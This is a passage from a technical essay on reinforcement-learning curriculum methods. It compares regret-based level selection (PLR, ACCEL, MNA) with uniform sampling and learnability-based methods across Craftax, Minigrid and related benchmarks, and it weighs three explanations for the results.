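None of the three used MaxMC, the score that Matthews and colleagues selected after tuning, so the rerun doesn't show that PLR would lose by this much with its best settings. The replay methods also had a learning rate of 0.0003, compared with 0.0002 for uniform sampling. Training only on replayed levels may have further hurt the performance of Robust PLR and ACCEL.

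Tuning probably had the opposite effect, favouring PACE over uniform sampling. Yuan and colleagues searched 210 combinations of buffer size, replay rate and temperature, none of which affects uniform sampling. They chose the combination using 20 randomly generated "evaluation levels". If these were also the test levels, the scores of PACE, and of any baseline tuned the same way, are somewhat too high.

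The paper also contradicts itself on which baseline was strongest. In the main text, PACE has an *interquartile mean* (the average of the middle half of the results) of 0.694, and robust PLR is the best baseline at 0.618. In the appendix, PACE has 0.750 and uniform sampling is the best baseline at 0.603, while robust PLR gets only 0.409. The rewards on individual levels agree with the appendix. For those rewards, the 95% confidence intervals for uniform sampling and PLR overlap, while those for robust PLR and ACCEL lie entirely below uniform sampling's, and PACE's lies entirely above it.

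In the same paper's Minigrid experiments, the older methods did beat uniform sampling. On 12 hand-designed mazes, PLR solved 70% and robust PLR and ACCEL 65% each, compared with 60% for uniform sampling and 83% for PACE. The older methods' failure in Craftax is therefore hard to blame on generally poor implementations.

Yuan and colleagues share no co-author with the earlier Craftax and XLand-MiniGrid papers, although they used the *JaxUED* code. Counting the result from Monette and colleagues, PLR has now failed to beat uniform sampling in two Craftax reruns, one of which used PLR's original score and replay settings. I would no longer treat PLR's 2024 win as reliable.

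PACE beats uniform sampling by 3.5 points, slightly more than the value of one intermediate achievement. The gain comes mainly from the harder test levels. On the level where uniform sampling did worst, PACE raised the average from 19.3 to 25.4. On the three levels where uniform sampling did best, the change ranged from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 1.7. For comparison, a recurrent network alone added about 8 points on the Craftax scoreboard. Yuan and colleagues did not compare PACE with NCC or SFL, so we don't yet know whether parameter change is a better guide in Craftax than generalised learnability.

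## First explanation: the regret estimates are inaccurate

PLR and ACCEL never compute true regret, so their poor results may come from bad estimates even if regret is a good goal. Rutherford and colleagues make this case in three steps:

- PLR and ACCEL rank levels by PVL or MaxMC, and both scores rely on the agent's value function.
- Neither score picks out the levels the agent can learn from, which are the ones it solves only sometimes.
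- Replaying the top-ranked levels is therefore little better than training on random ones.

The first step only describes the algorithms. The evidence for the other two comes from comparing the scores with success rates, examining the buffers' contents, and trying each score in other methods. Most of these experiments used JaxNav, the paper's robot navigation task, and some used Minigrid.

### How a poor value function distorts the scores

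Suppose levels give a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, with no discounting and λ = 1, and the value function predicts the same number V throughout an episode. If the agent has solved the level before, MaxMC is 1 − V. PVL counts only returns above the prediction, so its average over many attempts is p(1 − V), where p is the success rate.

An accurate value function would predict V = p. MaxMC would then equal 1 − p, the true regret, and PVL would equal p(1 − p), the learnability. Now suppose the value function can't tell levels apart and predicts 0.6 for all of them:

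| Success rate p | True regret (MaxMC if V = p) | Learnability (PVL if V = p) | MaxMC if V = 0.6 | PVL if V = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.4 | 0.04 |

MaxMC gives a mastered level and a half-solved one the same score of 0.4. Levels the agent has never solved score −0.6, so MaxMC can still separate them from levels the agent has solved at least once. Among the solved levels, however, the order depends on small random differences between predictions. PVL does worse here because it ranks the mastered level first.

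Minigrid's reward makes this worse because it falls with each step the agent takes. A maze solved in a tenth of the allowed time gives a reward of 0.91, and one solved in nine tenths of it gives 0.19. If the value function predicts 0.5 for both mazes, MaxMC is 0.41 for the quick one and −0.31 for the slow one, so it gives higher scores to short, easy mazes.

Rutherford and colleagues suspect that the robot's limited view of its surroundings leads to poor value estimates, and that these cause the problem. The robot's laser has a limited range and can't pass through walls, so its observations often don't show whether an opening leads to the goal or to a dead end. A direct test of this hypothesis would compare the value function's predictions with the returns that followed, or give the value function the whole map during training and check whether the scores improve.

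The hypothesis is also plausible in the other two environments. In XLand-MiniGrid the agent can't see the goal or the rules, so on its first attempt the value function must base its predictions on little more than the visible objects. A Craftax agent sees only a small part of its world. If its early value predictions are nearly the same on every level, MaxMC will mostly rank levels by the agent's luckiest result on each so far.

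### The correlation study

To see what the scores measure, Rutherford and colleagues ran their best PLR agent trained with MaxMC on random single-agent JaxNav maps for 5,000 steps. They selected 2,500 of these maps, 250 in each of ten bands of success rate from 0 to 1. They then ran the agent on each map again for 512 steps in 10 parallel copies and averaged the scores.

MaxMC did not correlate with learnability and correlated slightly with success rate. PVL correlated weakly with learnability, but its values were so scattered that some maps the agent had already mastered scored as high as the most learnable ones. The patterns were the same with the agent's reward in place of its success rate.

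The lack of correlation between MaxMC and learnability is weaker evidence that the regret estimates are inaccurate than it seems. Even a perfect measure of regret would have no linear correlation with learnability in a sample like this. As success rises from 0 to 1, the regret of a solvable map falls steadily, while learnability rises to its peak and then falls by the same amount, so the two halves cancel out. The result shows that MaxMC doesn't find learnable maps, but not whether it estimates regret.

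The correlation with success rate is more informative on that point, because on solvable maps an accurate regret estimate should fall sharply as success rises. MaxMC did not fall sharply, and the paper concludes that the usual scores tend to favour levels the agent already solves.

The even bands also make the scores look more useful than they would be in training, where the agent has already mastered most random maps. Suppose the agent has mastered 900 of 1,000 random maps and 20 are learnable. If half of the learnable maps score high enough to enter the buffer, but only 5% of the mastered ones do, the buffer gets 10 learnable maps and 45 mastered ones. A score with a weak correlation, like PVL, can therefore fill the buffer mostly with useless levels.

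### What the buffers contained

Rutherford and colleagues also measured the levels in each method's buffer at regular intervals and averaged the results over training, using three seeds:

| Levels | Mean learnability | Median learnability | Mean success | Median success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PLR buffer, PVL | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.85 | 0.96 |
| PLR buffer, MaxMC | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.84 | 0.98 |
| ACCEL buffer, PVL | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
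| ACCEL buffer, MaxMC | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| All random levels sampled by SFL | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.69 | 0.99 |
| Levels SFL selected | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.59 | 0.61 |

By this measure, the levels PLR and ACCEL saved for replay were hardly more learnable than random ones. The figure for random levels comes from SFL's agents, so small differences between rows mean little. But the levels SFL selected were at least ten times as learnable as those in any PLR or ACCEL buffer.

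An average over the whole buffer could hide a few good levels among the highest-scoring ones. Those matter most because, with the settings chosen for JaxNav, PLR's score-based replay used only the top 32 levels out of 1,000. Rutherford and colleagues therefore also looked at the 50 levels with the highest PVL or MaxMC, and found that their learnability was very low too. They found no statistically significant correlation between either score and learnability within the buffers.

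PLR's buffer contained some hard levels, even though the agent solved its levels 84% of the time on average. If the agent had solved every level at that rate, their mean learnability would have been 0.13. The actual figure was 0.02, so the agent must have nearly always solved or nearly always failed most levels. Some were impossible, since SFL's levels in JaxNav were considerably more solvable than PLR's.

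Collision penalties may explain how impossible maps got into the buffer. If the value function predicts a return of −3 on such a map and the agent once finishes with −1, its MaxMC score is about 2, even though no policy can reach the goal.

The maps differed less in their obvious features. SFL's maps had slightly longer shortest paths and slightly fewer walls than PLR's. When Rutherford and colleagues looked at examples, they found that the learnable maps made the robot turn often and steer closely around obstacles. ACCEL's maps tended to have the most walls, because its edits can keep adding them, but they required little complicated steering.

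### Changing only the score

The buffer measurements show that the selected levels had low learnability, but not that this harmed the agents. When Rutherford and colleagues replaced the score in PLR and ACCEL with learnability, the agents did better than with MaxMC in both single-agent JaxNav and Minigrid. They also ran SFL with PVL instead of learnability as its score, keeping either 100 or 1,000 levels, and the agents did worse.

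These swaps are the paper's best evidence that the score matters, because they leave most of the training procedure unchanged. They also show that other factors matter, since SFL with learnability outperformed PLR and ACCEL with learnability. One likely reason is that many scores in PLR's buffer are out of date. Learnability also has an advantage over MaxMC as an estimate, because it counts successes over several attempts at a level.

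Even accurate regret might still be a poor guide for choosing levels. To check this, Rutherford and colleagues built an oracle called *Perfect Regret*, which follows SFL's procedure but scores each level by its failure rate, 1 − p, and samples only solvable levels. In single-agent JaxNav, it was the only method that matched SFL on both worst-case success and hand-designed maps.

The oracle depends heavily on knowing which levels are solvable. An impossible map has a failure rate of 1, the highest possible score. With the JaxNav settings, SFL keeps only 2% of the maps it samples, so if 2% were impossible, those maps could fill the entire buffer. Rutherford and colleagues report that the same score did poorly when they used it to choose from all maps. The experiment shows that true regret works well in JaxNav, but it doesn't show that a practical method could estimate it.

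They also tried a score close to 1 − p that gives zero to levels the agent never solves, so it needs no outside information. It did about as well as learnability in JaxNav but performed poorly in XLand-MiniGrid. The score uses success counts rather than a value function, so poor value estimates can't explain its failure there.

### Does the explanation carry over?

The correlation study measured one agent in an environment where PLR worked fairly well. In single-agent JaxNav, agents trained by PLR with MaxMC had about 40% fewer weak levels than agents trained with uniform sampling, even though the levels in PLR's buffer were not much more learnable than random ones. PLR may have helped by filtering out some impossible maps. In that case, low learnability would explain why PLR did worse than SFL, but wouldn't by itself explain why PLR does worse than uniform sampling elsewhere.

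PLR lost to uniform sampling in the four-robot version of JaxNav, and Rutherford and colleagues cite this result as the reason for studying the scores, but they ran the correlation study with only one robot. With four, each robot's result also depends on what the others do. This could make the value estimates worse, but they didn't measure it.

*Return Dispersion as an Estimator of Learning Potential for Prioritized Level Replay* (2021) argues that scores based on value errors can fail when outcomes are partly random. It replaces PLR's score with the spread of the agent's returns over several attempts at a level. This change improved test returns in some Procgen games and lowered them in others, so removing the value function from the score did not reliably help.

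The most relevant evidence for Craftax and XLand-MiniGrid comes from the later methods. In XLand-MiniGrid, NCC had its large lead when it scored levels by learnability, but not when it used PVL. In Craftax, PACE outscored PLR with nearly the same buffer and replay rule, though tuning may explain part of the gap. Both results suggest the choice of score matters in these environments, but neither paper measured how far PVL or MaxMC was from true regret.

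### A better estimate of regret

If inaccurate regret estimates are the problem, a more accurate estimate should improve PLR and ACCEL. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (Mead, Lacerda and colleagues, 2025) proposes a new estimate, *Maximised Negative Advantage* (MNA). PVL gives high scores to levels where episodes go better than predicted. Episodes on difficult levels are more likely to go worse than predicted, so MNA scores levels on those episodes instead.

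At each step $t$, MNA looks ahead and computes

$$U_k=\sum_{j=0}^{k-1}\gamma^j r_{t+j}+\gamma^k V(s_{t+k}),$$

which is the reward the agent collects over the next $k$ steps plus the value function's prediction of what follows. For a horizon of $n$ steps, the estimated regret is

$$G_t^{(n)}=\max_{0\le k\le n}U_k-U_n.$$

The maximum represents what the agent could have achieved, and $U_n$ represents what it did achieve. In a deterministic environment, the agent could repeat its first $k$ actions and continue from there, so the maximum can't exceed the best possible return if the value function is accurate. A learned value function may overestimate, which can push the maximum above that limit. MNA averages over all horizons, with weights that decrease with $n$ at a rate set by λ, and then over all steps of the episode. A level the agent has never solved gets a score of 0.

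Suppose the value function predicts 0.5, 0.8 and 0.6 at the three steps of an episode, on a level the agent has solved before. Success pays 1 at the end, γ is 1 and λ is 0.95:

| Outcome | PVL | MaxMC | MNA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.01 |
| Failure | 0 | 0.37 | 0.67 |

MNA can also rank levels sensibly when the value function predicts the same value for all of them. In the earlier example, where that prediction is 0.6, a failure scores 0.6 and a success scores 0 under the same simplifications. Mastered levels then average 0, half-solved levels 0.3, and levels solved one time in ten 0.54, which matches the order of their true regret.

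Mead and colleagues tested MNA in ordinary Minigrid, in a version with a key and a locked door, and in Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes onto marked squares. They also used it to train a level generator called DEGen, which fills in each part of a level as the agent sees it. The generator can therefore receive a reward for each part it adds, instead of a single score for the whole level.

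They ran each method eight times. The table gives the average share of attempts solved on hand-designed test levels, of which there were eight for each version of Minigrid and 20 for Sokoban:

| Method and score | Minigrid | Key Minigrid | Sokoban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform sampling | 76% | 52% | 0% |
| SFL | 88% | 68% | 2% |
| PLR, PVL | 75% | 3% | 13% |
| PLR, MaxMC | 83% | 29% | 36% |
| PLR, MNA | 92% | 84% | 36% |
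| ACCEL, PVL | 87% | 45% | 16% |
| ACCEL, MaxMC | 86% | 72% | 51% |
| ACCEL, MNA | 91% | 90% | 21% |
| DEGen, MNA | 96% | 93% | 49% |

The Key Minigrid results strongly support the idea that inaccurate regret estimates cause PLR's poor performance. Few random mazes there require the key, but all eight test mazes do. PLR with either of the usual scores did worse than uniform sampling, as it did in the Craftax reruns. Replacing MaxMC with MNA raised PLR's success rate from 29% to 84%, well above that of uniform sampling.

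PLR and ACCEL with MNA also beat SFL by a wide margin in Key Minigrid. Mead and colleagues suggest that SFL may lose useful information by using only whether each episode succeeded. SFL had the same settings as in ordinary Minigrid, so more tuning might have improved its results. In ordinary Minigrid, the standard errors are 2 percentage points for PLR with MNA and 4 for SFL, so the four-point difference between the two methods could easily be due to chance.

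In Sokoban, ACCEL did much better with MaxMC than with MNA, and PLR did equally well with both. Four of the 20 puzzles were not solved by any method. A single unreachable box makes a Sokoban level impossible, so most random levels can't be solved, and many of the rest are probably difficult. Mead and colleagues suggest that MaxMC suits this kind of environment better because there is less need to search for hard levels. ACCEL could also add or remove one box and its target square at a time, which allowed difficulty to rise gradually. If MNA were a more accurate estimate of regret, and regret were always the right goal, ACCEL should not have done so much worse with it.

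DEGen depended on MNA as well. With PVL or MaxMC, it did no better than uniform sampling in either version of Minigrid, and usually worse. A generator trained to maximise a score probably exploits errors in it more than PLR does, because PLR can only choose among levels that turn up at random. With MNA, DEGen had by far its biggest advantage in the largest key mazes:

| Grid size | PLR, MNA | ACCEL, MNA | DEGen, MNA |
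|---|---|---|---|
| 13 × 13 | 84% | 90% | 93% |
| 17 × 17 | 77% | 57% | 78% |
| 21 × 21 | 43% | 31% | 80% |

The test mazes stayed the same, but training at the two larger sizes used half as many updates and a lower starting learning rate, so the rows differ in more than maze size. The comparison doesn't include SFL or uniform sampling at the two larger sizes. A DEGen training run on the smaller key mazes took about 26 hours, compared with 11 for SFL and 7 for PLR.

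Mead and colleagues point out a problem with MaxMC that matters for Craftax, although they did not test MNA there or in XLand-MiniGrid. MaxMC compares the best total for a whole episode with predictions of the reward still to come, which makes sense only if the reward arrives at the end. Suppose a Craftax agent's best result on a level is 27 points, and it is on course to match that. Once it has collected 20 points, an accurate value function predicts the remaining 7, so MaxMC records a gap of 20 even though the agent is matching its best result. Using only the prediction at the start of the episode, as Jiang and colleagues did for dense rewards, avoids this error.

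MNA adds collected rewards to its predictions, so it doesn't have this problem. XLand-MiniGrid attempts end in success or failure, so MNA could be used there without changes. In Craftax, it would need a different rule for excluding hopeless levels, because no episode counts as solved.

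## Second explanation: the tests favoured uniform sampling

Even a perfect estimate of regret might not have changed the Craftax result, because regret-based training aims to improve an agent's worst levels and the test measured average reward on ordinary ones. Matthews and colleagues gave three reasons of this kind for their own findings:

- The 20 test levels came from the generator that uniform sampling trains on.
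- That generator nearly always produces solvable levels of good quality, so training on unselected levels costs the agent little.
- Robust PLR made fewer policy updates than uniform sampling for the same number of simulator steps.

If these reasons are enough, robust PLR and ACCEL may be good methods that ran under unfavourable conditions.

### Average reward on ordinary levels

Uniform sampling trains the agent to maximise its average return over the generator's levels, and the Craftax test measured that same average. A method that selects levels trains for a different average, so it can beat uniform sampling on this test only if the selected levels speed up learning enough to make up for the mismatch.

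Suppose 95% of levels are ordinary, 5% are of a rare and awkward kind, and a perfect player would earn 30 points on either. Agent A earns 30 points on ordinary levels and 10 on rare ones, while agent B earns 28 and 25. A has the higher average, 29.0 to 27.9, but its maximum regret is 20 points and B's is 5. A regret-based method is meant to produce agents like B. A test on 20 random levels would usually favour A, and would have a 36% chance of including no rare levels.

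Matthews and colleagues note that regret-based methods generally do better on held-out levels, such as the hand-designed ones in the early papers, which looked quite different from the training levels.

A benefit can still show up on random test levels if performance is measured on the worst of them. Rutherford and colleagues found one for PLR and ACCEL in Minigrid by counting the levels on which agents did poorly. On mazes with fewer obstacles, uniform sampling did about as well as the other methods, but it still did worse than SFL on the easier JaxNav maps.

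An easy test can hide a real difference between methods. In the Craftax test, however, the agents earned only about an eighth of the available reward, so a better method had plenty of room to score higher.

### Good levels and lost updates

At 65,536 simulator steps per update, the Craftax budget of a billion steps allowed about 15,260 updates under uniform sampling. Robust PLR, at a replay rate of 0.8, made about 12,210 updates and would have needed 1.25 billion steps to make as many as uniform sampling. ACCEL made about 10,170.

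Robust PLR also can't train until its buffer holds enough levels to replay. By default, the *JaxUED* code waits until the buffer is half full, which in Craftax would take two rounds, or less than 1% of the budget.

Losing a fifth of the updates is worthwhile if most random levels are useless. As a simple model, suppose the agent learns either something or nothing from each level, and all useful levels are equally useful. If 50% of levels are useful, uniform sampling trains on them for half of its steps. Robust PLR with perfect selection does so for 80% of its steps, which is much better. If 90% are useful, uniform sampling trains on them for 90% of its steps and does better than Robust PLR even with perfect selection.

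The break-even point in this model is where the share of useful levels equals the replay rate. That share may well be below 80% for random mazes, which include blocked goals and trivial routes, and could easily be above 80% for Craftax worlds. This would explain why robust PLR beat ordinary PLR in the original maze experiments but not in Craftax.

The argument is weaker for XLand-MiniGrid, where a random ruleset is often too hard to be useful. At PLR's replay rate of 0.95, even the robust version would have lost only 5% of its updates.

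There are two reasons to doubt that lost updates mattered much in Craftax. First, ten times as many steps barely helped the recurrent agent, so a 20% cut seems unlikely to hurt much. However, that agent had a different network, and a learning rate that falls during training may make the comparison less reliable. Second, ordinary PLR trains on all its steps, yet it did worse than uniform sampling in both reruns.

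### How selection can mislead the agent

Replaying some levels more often than others also changes what the agent comes to expect. Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2022) call this *curriculum-induced covariate shift* in *Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design*. Their example is a self-driving car that trains on icy roads far more often than it will encounter them. Ice is hard to see in advance, so the car may learn to drive slowly even in fair weather.

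The shift is harmless if the agent can tell which level it is on. Let τ be everything the agent has observed and done so far, and let $\overline P(\theta)$ be how often level θ occurs in the real task. The value of following policy π from this point is

$$\overline V(\pi\mid\tau)=\sum_\theta \overline P(\theta\mid\tau)\,V(\pi\mid\tau,\theta),\qquad \overline P(\theta\mid\tau)\propto \overline P(\theta)\,P(\tau\mid\theta).$$

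The first factor in the sum is the probability of being on level θ given the history, and the second is the value of the policy on that level. Selection replaces $\overline P(\theta)$ with the frequency of the level in training. If only one level fits the history, its probability is 1 either way, and the best action is the same as long as training includes every level that can occur in the task. If several levels fit, the agent has to weigh them by how common they are, and it has learned the wrong frequencies from training.

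Jiang and colleagues tested this with a task in which the agent crosses up to eight rooms and then eats either an apple or a banana, without knowing which is correct. A correct apple gives a reward of 3, a correct banana gives 10, and the apple is correct on 70% of levels. Always choosing the banana earns 0.3 × 10 = 3.0 on average, compared with 0.7 × 3 = 2.1 for the apple. If replay raised the share of apple levels to 80%, the apple would earn 2.4 in training and the banana 2.0. The agent would then learn to choose the apple and earn 2.1 in the real task instead of 3.0.

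In their experiment, robust PLR did worse than uniform sampling because the share of apple levels kept rising and falling. Uniform sampling also did poorly, levelling off at a return of about 1.0, because crossing many rooms is hard to learn without a curriculum. Selecting levels by regret worked best when each fruit was correct as often as in the true distribution.

They also built a racing task with invisible patches of ice. These are the average returns on Formula 1 tracks that the agents had not trained on, with standard errors over ten runs:

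| Ice on the test tracks | Uniform sampling | Robust PLR | SAMPLR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare, as in the real task | 581 ± 23 | 543 ± 21 | 616 ± 6 |
| 20% of the track | 332 ± 63 | 323 ± 60 | 393 ± 13 |
| 40% of the track | 95 ± 41 | 43 ± 38 | 195 ± 11 |

SAMPLR, their corrected version of robust PLR, still selects tracks by regret. But at each step, a second simulator copies the car's state and redraws the ice according to its true frequency, given what the car has experienced so far. The agent trains on the reward and next state from that second simulator. This requires knowing the true frequencies and being able to restart the simulator from any state.

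The differences between uniform sampling and robust PLR in the table are within the margin of error. Robust PLR also showed the agent less ice than uniform sampling did. Jiang and colleagues suggest that this is because ice-free tracks allow higher returns, and regret grows with the size of the returns. So we can't assume that regret-based selection exposes the agent to more of the difficult cases, even though it's supposed to.

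A Craftax agent sees only 9 × 11 tiles and has to guess where the nearest iron or ladder is. The selection methods favoured worlds that tended to have resources near the starting point, so agents may have learned to search there for too long. This would fit the poor result of ACCEL with unrestricted swaps, whose replayed levels differed most from normal ones. The levels replayed by both versions of PLR probably differed less. Matthews and colleagues didn't measure how the agents searched.

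In XLand-MiniGrid the agent can't see the goal or the rules, so the frequencies it learned in training matter most on its first attempt at a ruleset. On later attempts it has more information about the ruleset it's playing, so the effect of the shift should fade.

### Uniform sampling in two maze libraries

Regret-based methods made their name partly in mazes, by beating uniform sampling on hand-designed test levels. Two JAX libraries repeated these experiments and disagreed about how good uniform sampling is. The table shows the average share of test mazes solved, over ten runs for each JAX result:

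| Code and training mazes | Uniform sampling | Ordinary PLR | Robust PLR | ACCEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier PyTorch code | 62% | – | 71% | 75% |
| *minimax* | 55% | – | 82% | 83% |
| *JaxUED*, up to 60 walls | 69% | 72% | 66% | 72% |
| *JaxUED*, up to 25 walls | 54% | 47% | 46% | – |

In the *minimax* paper, Jiang and colleagues report that robust PLR beat uniform sampling by 27 percentage points, a lead far too large to be chance. (*JaxUED* quotes lower *minimax* results of 70% for robust PLR and 73% for ACCEL, probably from an earlier version of the paper.) In *JaxUED*, robust PLR is 3 points behind uniform sampling, while PLR and ACCEL are 3 points ahead, or about 1 to 1.5 standard errors.

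Both libraries run much faster than the PyTorch code. In *minimax*, the basic versions of uniform sampling, robust PLR and ACCEL ran 20 to 26 times faster. The speed-up of more than 120 times is for PAIRED, the method with a learned level builder, when it also uses a newer type of recurrent network. *JaxUED* lists run times of 1.5 hours for uniform sampling and 1 hour for robust PLR, compared with 63 and 119 hours in PyTorch, although the hardware was different.

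The *minimax* experiments gave every method 30,000 updates, which took about 246 million simulator steps for uniform sampling and roughly twice as many for robust PLR at a replay rate of 0.5. *JaxUED* instead fixed the budget at 246 million steps, so robust PLR made only about 15,000 updates, which is why it ran faster than uniform sampling. The smaller number of updates could explain much of the difference between robust PLR's 82% and 66%. ACCEL's result in the table is from a run with more steps than the others.

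The number of updates can't explain why uniform sampling rose from 55% to 69%, because uniform sampling made 30,000 updates in both libraries. One likely reason is how the code handles the end of an episode. Earlier code began every round with a fresh batch of levels and cut off any unfinished episodes. *JaxUED* lets uniform sampling continue these episodes in the next round and draws a new maze each time one ends. If an agent needs 32 steps per maze, uniform sampling gives it eight different mazes in a 256-step round, whereas the replay methods give it the same maze eight times. Other differences between the two libraries may also have contributed.

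The PPO settings in *JaxUED* may have favoured uniform sampling as well. For *minimax*, Jiang and colleagues tuned each method separately:

| PPO setting | *minimax*, uniform sampling | *minimax*, robust PLR | *JaxUED*, all methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 0.0001 | 0.0003 | 0.0001 |
| Discount factor γ | 0.995 | 0.999 | 0.995 |
| Bonus for varied actions | 0.001 | 0 | 0.001 |

*JaxUED* therefore trained all methods with the settings that had worked best for uniform sampling in *minimax*. Using the same settings makes the comparison unfair if the methods need different ones.

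A fair comparison should hold steps or updates equal depending on which is scarce, and on a GPU it may be neither. The *minimax* library includes a parallel version of robust PLR that plays new levels in half of the simulator copies and replays old ones in the other half. It solved 80% of the test mazes and finished in about three hours, as uniform sampling did, despite using twice as many copies. Within that codebase, regret-based selection also did better than uniform sampling at equal running time.

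The test mazes in both libraries came from outside the training generator, so testing on familiar levels can't explain why uniform sampling did well in *JaxUED*. The 25-wall results also count against this explanation, because the training mazes there were sparser and level selection had more room to help. *JaxUED* describes uniform sampling as significantly better than the other methods in that setting. But judging by the printed standard deviations, uniform sampling's 7-point lead over PLR is only about 1.4 standard errors and could be chance.

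Matthews and colleagues built their Craftax experiments on *JaxUED*, so they probably used the stronger version of uniform sampling. Large batches may have helped it further. The Craftax experiments used 1,024 simulator copies, and in the *minimax* experiments, increasing the number of copies from 32 to 2,048 clearly improved results on the test mazes for both uniform sampling and the replay methods.

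### When rare levels decide the outcome

A more favourable test for regret-based training would use levels that matter a lot but seldom appear in training. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) built such a test in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* to study *goal misgeneralisation*, in which an agent remains capable in new situations but pursues the wrong goal.

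In one of their environments, a mouse has to find cheese in a maze, and the cheese is nearly always in the top left corner. Going to the corner therefore works almost as well as going to the cheese. Only the rare levels with the cheese elsewhere, called *distinguishing levels*, give the agent a reason to learn the right goal.

Suppose 1% of training levels are distinguishing and returns lie between 0 and 1. Always going to the corner lowers an agent's average return by at most 0.01, so training can come within 0.01 of the best average and still produce the wrong goal. But the agent's regret on a distinguishing level can be close to 1, so a chooser that maximises regret would pick those levels repeatedly.

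Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove both halves of this argument. If training leaves a shortfall of ε and the share of distinguishing levels is no larger than ε, some policy within ε of the best average return pursues the wrong goal wherever it can. By contrast, a policy whose maximum regret is within ε of the lowest possible is also within ε of the best average return on any mixture of levels. The second result assumes the agent sees the whole level, and a weaker version holds if it doesn't.

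They then trained agents with uniform sampling, robust PLR and ACCEL in three small JAX environments. The share of distinguishing levels ranged from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10, with 0 and 100% as reference points, and they tested the agents only on distinguishing levels:

- **Cheese in the Corner:** Uniform sampling produced the wrong goal until about 10% of training levels were distinguishing. All the regret-based methods learned the right goal at 1%, and some at lower shares.
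- **Cheese on a Dish:** The cheese usually lies on a dish, and the wrong goal is to go to the dish. Uniform sampling needed only about 1%. Training for much longer made it slightly more robust.
- **Keys and Chests:** The mouse collects keys to open chests. Most training levels have 3 keys and 10 chests, while distinguishing levels have 10 keys and 3 chests, so an agent with the wrong goal wastes time on keys it doesn't need. Uniform sampling again needed about 10%.

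Most of this difference would not have shown up if the test had used the training mixture. If only 1% of levels distinguish a corner-seeking agent from a cheese-seeking agent, their average returns could differ by at most 0.01. This is the best evidence that the choice of test levels can hide what regret-based training achieves.

In Keys and Chests, though, uniform sampling outperformed ACCEL when ACCEL had to estimate regret from experience. The estimate was the agent's best return so far on a level minus its current average. Suppose each opened chest is worth one point. On a distinguishing level, the agent could open all three chests, but its best result is 1 and its average is 0.8, so the estimated regret is 0.2 but the true regret is 2.2. On a common level, where the three keys also let it open three chests, its best is 3 and its average is 2.5, so the estimate of 0.5 is correct. ACCEL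 would then favour the common level.

When Abdel Sadek and colleagues computed the best possible return exactly, ACCEL learned the right goal in all three environments, even with only one distinguishing level in 100,000. In that case the full advantage required both rare levels and accurate regret, so the explanation based on the tests and the one based on poor estimates can both be true.

These environments were designed so that uniform sampling would fail, and it is unclear whether Craftax has rare worlds where a bad habit is penalised in the same way. In the main experiments, ACCEL's edits did not create distinguishing levels. In a further experiment where its edits could create them, ACCEL learned the right goal even when the training generator never produced a distinguishing level.

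### Selection can still win on ordinary levels

In XLand-MiniGrid, SFL beat uniform sampling on randomly sampled rulesets, although it trained only on selected ones. Testing on the training generator is therefore not enough to make uniform sampling unbeatable. The benefit of good selection can evidently outweigh a large shift away from the tested distribution.

Rutherford and colleagues did compare SFL with uniform sampling on more generous terms than the Craftax experiment would have, because they matched running times instead of simulator steps. With its XLand-MiniGrid settings, SFL uses about 203 million simulator steps for each selection of levels and about 134 million for the training before the next selection. If both methods had been given equal steps, as in the Craftax experiment, SFL would have made only about 40% as many updates as uniform sampling. We therefore can't tell from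 their result how SFL would do at equal steps.

The XLand-MiniGrid results for NCC, which learns a probability for each level, avoid this problem. NCC had its large lead when it scored levels by learnability, but not when it used PVL, and neither the test levels nor the number of updates can explain that difference.

In Craftax, the learnability methods also beat PLR on levels from the normal generator, but the PPO settings differed and the methods did not clearly beat uniform sampling. PACE, which scores levels by how much they change the policy, is a better counterexample because it beat uniform sampling with the same number of simulator steps. However, tuning may have inflated its lead.

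The PACE experiments also give little sign that the older methods sacrificed average reward to do better on difficult levels, since none of them beat uniform sampling on more than 3 of the 20 test levels. Twenty levels could miss a rare kind of world, but the worst-case results of Monette and colleagues in Craftax support the same conclusion.

The test conditions explain robust PLR's result better than ordinary PLR's. Robust PLR lost a fifth of its updates because it doesn't train on random levels, most of which were good. Ordinary PLR kept all its updates and spent half of its training on normal levels, so neither fewer updates nor a distribution shift convincingly explains why it lost in the reruns.

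The remaining uncertainty is about unusual Craftax worlds, such as ones where the nearest iron is far from the starting point. A fair test would give each method the same number of updates and its own PPO settings, then compare the agents on both unusual and normal worlds.

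## Third explanation: regret is the wrong target

If high-regret levels are poor for training, better regret estimates and fairer tests would not help PLR or ACCEL much. Some regret comes from information the agent can't see, so training can't remove it. The regret that training can remove is highest on levels the agent almost never solves, which may be too hard to learn from.

### Regret that training can't remove

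*Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward et al., 2024) shows how a level chooser that maximises regret can get stuck when information is hidden from the agent. Its example mixes ordinary mazes with *T-mazes*, where a corridor splits left and right and the agent can't see which end has the goal. In a T-maze, the agent gets 1 for turning the correct way and −1 for turning the wrong way. In an ordinary maze, it gets 0.9 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise.

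Suppose the agent turns left with probability q. If the goal is on the left, its expected return is q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1. A policy made for that one level would always turn left and get 1, so the agent's regret is 2(1 − q). If the goal is on the right, its regret is 2q.

| Probability of turning left | Regret, goal on the left | Regret, goal on the right | Larger of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
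| 0.75 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In a T-maze, the agent can do no better than flip a coin, which leaves an *irreducible regret* of 1.0. An agent that always fails on an ordinary maze has a regret of only 0.9. The chooser will therefore keep picking T-mazes even after the agent is doing as well as it can on them, and the agent may never learn to solve an ordinary maze. Beukman and colleagues call this *regret stagnation*.

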